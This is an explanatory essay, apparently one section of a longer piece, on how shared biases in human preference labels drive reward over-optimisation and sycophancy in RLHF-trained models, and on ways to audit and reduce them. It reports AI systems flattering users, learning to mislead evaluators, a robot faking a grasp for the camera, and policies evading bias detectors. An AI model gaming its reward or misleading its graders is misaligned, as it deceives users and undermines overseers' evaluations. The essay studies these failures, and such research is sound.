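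The average combines very different results, though. When users made moral or personal claims that the grader considered invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavoured it by 2.3 points. This may be because Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such voters reward agreement more than independent annotators do, since they may share the misconception in the prompt. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so this comparison cannot confirm that explanation.

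### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say how much the ratings alone contributed.

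OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they could not fully explain why. They were worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

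Users who like an answer may be worse at checking it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval can raise evaluators' error rates.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model would overrate some outputs even if annotators made no mistakes. As training continues, the policy finds more of these outputs, so the score keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

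In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed this with human readers. They trained models to write summaries, with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the reference model. As the penalties weakened, the reward model predicted better and better summaries, but people's preference for them rose and then fell. Some of the over-optimised summaries contained rows of question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

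Accuracy can start to fall early in training, even as the training score rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions raised its training score from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. On a larger test after training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon.

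Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. A large reward model stood in for the annotators, and smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 of its choices. The achievable improvement grew roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Once K exceeds about ln M, moving further gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Extra data also helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40 per cent.

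The same pattern held when random noise changed 33.6 per cent of the labels. But the large reward model also defined true quality in this experiment, so the results show only what happens when a reward model wrongly predicts its annotators' preferences. If real annotators shared a mistake, it would be part of the standard for true quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. When that feedback comes from the same annotators, it can help the reward model predict their preferences more accurately, but it can't correct mistakes they share.

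### Why unstated criteria hide the problem

A reader could object to a rubric that gave points for sounding sure. But if annotators favor answers that sound sure and don't give reasons for their choices, the preference shows up only as a pattern across thousands of choices, and no individual choice looks suspicious.

Annotators can agree more often as their shared bias gets worse, which makes the data look better. If two annotators each independently choose the confident wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, they will agree 52 per cent of the time. If each chooses it 90 per cent of the time, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. Testing the reward model on further choices by the same people doesn't help, because a model that has learned their bias will predict those choices well. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators failed to detect preferences that researchers had swapped,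 and that reward models learned the resulting errors with no visible change in the standard measures.

Writing the criteria down is only a partial defence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an LLM judge whose rubrics emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rubrics played those values down. Such a problem may be easy to miss, because few people would object to "supportive" in a rubric, but a developer who finds it can edit the wording.

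When annotators make the same mistake in judging fiction, there may be no fact that reveals it. Editors who trained at the same magazine might all undervalue comic stories, and each would see the others' choices as confirmation of good taste.

### How much do biased labels matter?

Some people expect biased labels to do little harm, because neural networks can learn despite many bad labels. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. Language models also acquire most of their abilities from training on text, before annotators judge their outputs, and the penalty used in reinforcement learning keeps them close to that starting point. On this view, annotators' biases might make a model somewhat prone to flattery but would not ruin it.

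Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that human error differs from noise because people's mistakes are regular. The most accurate model of their ratings therefore includes the mistakes, and a system that maximises those ratings will favour behaviour that people mistakenly rate highly. A small example comes from the 2017 project that taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Another robot in the project was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the object.

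The result with digits does not answer Yudkowsky's argument, because it requires the correct label to be the most common one, and in the 60 per cent example the most common label is wrong. But some regular errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every output leaves the ranking unchanged. An error becomes dangerous when it favours something the policy can easily produce more of, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures suggest that such errors are mild on average, while Shapira and colleagues' tests show that optimisation makes them worse on the prompts where they occur. A small average loss could therefore include serious losses on the questions that annotators find hardest to check.

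*Training AI to do alignment research*, an optimistic essay, suggests avoiding questions on which graders already have firm opinions. For example, developers would train a model on how student loan policies affect university enrolment rather than on whether guns should be legal. They would reward it for reasoning well from evidence. The essay accepts that graders' politics would still influence their judgements, and aims only for better conclusions than people would otherwise reach. One commenter objected that the real danger is work that looks good but has subtle faults. Graders without opinions on a question may be no better at noticing such faults.

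### Looking for the error

Gold items can reveal a shared error if the developer designs them for it. Suppose 5 per cent of a gold set pairs a confidently worded wrong answer with a hesitantly worded right one. Annotators who get 40 per cent of these pairs right, and 95 per cent of everything else, will score 92 per cent overall, which is high enough to hide the problem. If the developer instead builds 100 such pairs and reports them separately, she will see the 40 per cent score. For fiction, she could pad a story and see whether editors like it more. The editor who chose longer stories when she was tired shows that a bias can also depend on the annotator's state. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for such errors.

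Finding a bias is easier than removing it safely. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a mistaken user. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy may learn to evade. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing a corresponding component from the reward models' internal calculations. The same method could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses.

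Penalising one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length while training a small model, and its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither its expressed confidence nor its accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of outputs cannot show whether a correction has removed a bias or shifted it. They recommend training a language model with the corrected reward model, then checking the trained model's outputs for several biases at once. They surveyed 30 published methods, and none of the papers reported enough to show that a bias was gone.

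### Helping the annotators

More time should help when annotators choose wrongly because they haven't checked the answers. The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions might have done better with an hour and an internet connection, although Sharma and colleagues didn't test this. More time helps less when an annotator can't follow the explanation or prefers a warmer answer. On matters of taste, thinking longer may even make people's preferences less consistent.

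AI-written critiques can help annotators notice flaws they would otherwise miss. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. Two years later, another OpenAI team trained models to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the models made that mistake less often than the models did alone.

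A mistaken critique can create a new shared error if every annotator reads it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people checking AI-suggested labels for tables of emissions. Requiring them to supply corrections raised their accuracy only from 66 to 68 per cent, and performance bonuses made no meaningful difference. Annotators who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, might expose bad arguments, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that stronger debaters have improved LLM judges' accuracy only modestly.

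Annotators with different training are useful because they may make different mistakes. If specialists choose the confident wrong answer only 20 per cent of the time and supply half the labels, the overall rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent, so most labels favour the right answer. Comparing the two groups' choices before pooling them is better still, because the pairs on which they differ show where to look for an error. The developer then needs outside evidence about which group is right, and the comparison will not reveal mistakes that both groups make.
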